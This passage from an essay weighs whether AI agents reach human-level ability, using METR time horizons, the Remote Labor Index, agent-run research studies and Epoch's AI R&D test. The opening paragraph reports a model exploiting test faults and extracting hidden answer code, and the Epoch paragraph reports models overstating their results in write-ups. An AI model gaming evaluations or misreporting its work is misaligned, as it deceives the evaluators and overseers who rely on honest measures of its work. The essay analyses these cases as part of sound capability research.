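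Cheating also makes ability hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had tried in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it ignored them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It didn't consider any of these estimates robust. On Harding and Sharadin's account of ability, a model that cheats isn't trying to do the task, so its cheating doesn't show whether it could have done it. The 11.3 hours may therefore understate what Sol was able to do, though an employer would still have good reason to supervise it.

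It is hard to say whether Sol is typical. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentary page, reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. It also says that, as of October 2026, METR had published no 80% horizon for the newest models, so less is known about how long a task they can complete reliably than about how long a task they can complete half the time.

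The people in these comparisons are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, not ordinary adults. METR also takes the human time only from successful attempts, although some experts fail. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A model that completes half of all week-long programming tasks falls short of a perfect programmer, but hardly any human could do as well across all of METR's subjects.

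METR gives several reasons why a long horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a programmer's job. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models are compared with people new to the project, such as contractors, who lack an experienced employee's memory of past conversations and knowledge of the company's code. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test, which can pass code that no colleague would want to maintain.

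### Research without a known answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research whose quality only an expert could judge. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. Neither paper was public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training.

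The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and as much access to computers as the original authors thought necessary. They could search the web, run experiments and ask AI reviewers for comments. The original authors then graded the papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering on their own. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

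Both agents made poor research decisions. They started with sensible ideas, much like those of the original authors, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the study. Both spent less than half their budget, although they had been encouraged to use it, and both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

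Better tools probably wouldn't have fixed this, since Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. But two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had taken months, and most people could never write an acceptable NeurIPS paper.

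Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results.

Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of whether models can invent such a method. Even with that knowledge, they didn't fully solve the problem, which suggests that coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

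The AI companies report more success in their own laboratories. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model after receiving fairly vague instructions, and Anthropic said that people now made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in some of its work, according to The Decoder. These are large claims about the ability that the agents lacked in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. They are hard to weigh because a company can choose which successes to describe, and most decisions about direction may be small, so people could still be making all the important ones.

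An outside estimate partly supports the companies. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmarks (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI probably accounted for much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence. More computing power could also have contributed. But a tool can double a team's speed without being able to replace anyone on it.

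### Learning on the job and manual work

None of these studies tests whether a system gets better at a job over several weeks. The freelance projects and METR's tasks are self-contained, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for only six days. Yet nearly every adult learns a job this way. A new employee who asks where to find last year's invoices usually doesn't have to ask again the next month, and after three months she does many things faster and better than in her first week.

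The best available measurements are old. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new memories, despite two years of rapid progress in other areas. Today's harnesses can keep notes for a model to search. These notes should be enough for the invoices, but it is less clear that they would help with a skill that is hard to put into words, such as knowing which of a manager's requests are urgent.

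Someone could test whether a system learns on the job by giving it and a new employee the same work for six weeks and comparing how much each improves. The system should be allowed to use any notes and software. If it were still making its first-week mistakes in the sixth week, better tools would not have fixed the problem. If it improved as much as the employee, it would hardly matter that the model's weights hadn't changed.

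The main comparisons also leave out physical work. The Remote Labor Index excludes it, and almost all of METR's tasks involve software or computer security. Astra once steered a real car around a slow course, on its second attempt, but most adults can also cook, clean and carry shopping upstairs in an unfamiliar house.

Specialised machines do some physical jobs very well. Industrial robots weld car bodies faster and more precisely than people, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. But a welding robot, a driverless taxi and a language model don't count as a single human-level machine unless somebody has made them work together.

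### Which gaps could rule a system out

If a system has a weakness that ordinary people rarely have, and better tools don't remove it, the system may well lack something that human-level intelligence requires. A system that only falls short of experts has uneven skills, as people do.

| Gap | People who can do it | Effect of better tools | Recent progress | Could it rule a system out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
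| Professional freelance projects | Specialists, each in their own field | Some improvement | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | No |
| Long programming tasks | Skilled programmers | Unclear | Horizon doubling every three to four months | No |
| Inventing research methods | A small number of researchers | Little in the one study that changed them | Unclear | No |
| Keeping a long project on course | Many adults, in work they know | Little in the same study | Unclear | Possibly |
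| Learning over several weeks | Nearly all adults | Notes help, but nobody knows how much | None between GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Yes |
| Housework and similar manual jobs | Most adults | A robot body is essential | Not covered by these studies | Only if physical tasks count |

Keeping a project on course is the hardest ability to classify. Most adults couldn't have written the research papers, but they can respect a page limit and notice that they have days left to improve something. The agents' failure to do these things looks more basic than a lack of scientific talent. But people also abandon plans too early, ignore instructions and waste time. Nobody has measured how often they would do so in the same six days, so the evidence that the agents are worse than people at this is suggestive at best.

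The argument from lasting learning is stronger, because people's ability to retain what they learn isn't in doubt. Its weakness is the evidence about machines. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, and anyone arguing that Astra or Fable 5.2 falls short of human level needs to show that good notes can't make up for what the model forgets.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

One popular explanation is that AI does well when a computer can check the answer and badly when success is a matter of judgment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task in November 2026. A plausible cause is that companies can train a model by trial and error millions of times in mathematics or programming, where the check is automatic, but not when it takes a year to find out whether a research direction was good.

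On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The models' tasks included designing an evaluation that METR could use and grading philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's older tasks, which were easier to check.

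The papers that Kirgis and colleagues collected support the same conclusion, but they aren't entirely independent evidence, because Kapoor and Narayanan both worked on that study.

The Remote Labor Index doesn't fit the explanation well. No program can check whether a logo or a piece of music is good enough, so people judge every project. Scores have still risen sixteenfold in 13 months. Even in October 2025, the agents' few successes were mostly in creative work such as sound effects, advertisements and logos. Many of their failures were in architecture and game development, where faults are often easier to check objectively, such as a floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch.

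Epoch's experiment poses the opposite problem for the explanation. An agent can measure how much a training method helps and try again as often as its budget allows, yet two strong models fell far short of the human result. A measure of success evidently isn't enough when there are too many possible methods to try and each test is expensive.

It is also difficult to show that the gap is growing. The time horizon has no upper limit and doubles every few months, but a research paper is either accepted or rejected. An agent's papers could improve steadily for years and still be rejected, just as steady progress on the freelance projects at first produced scores near zero. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This seems inconsistent with the finding that none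 of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent without being one that METR needs. The change still suggests that models are improving at open-ended work too, though nobody can say how fast. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

Open-ended tasks also tend to take longer than checkable ones, depend more on unwritten knowledge, and be judged by experts. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving agents short open-ended tasks that ordinary people can also do, such as planning a birthday party.

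Progress on open-ended work may depend heavily on whether AI can judge it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and they spotted many of the faults that human experts later found. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use them to reward good attempts, much as they use automatic checks in mathematics, and open-ended work would lose much of its special difficulty. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would include some good papers to see whether the AI reviewers could identify them.
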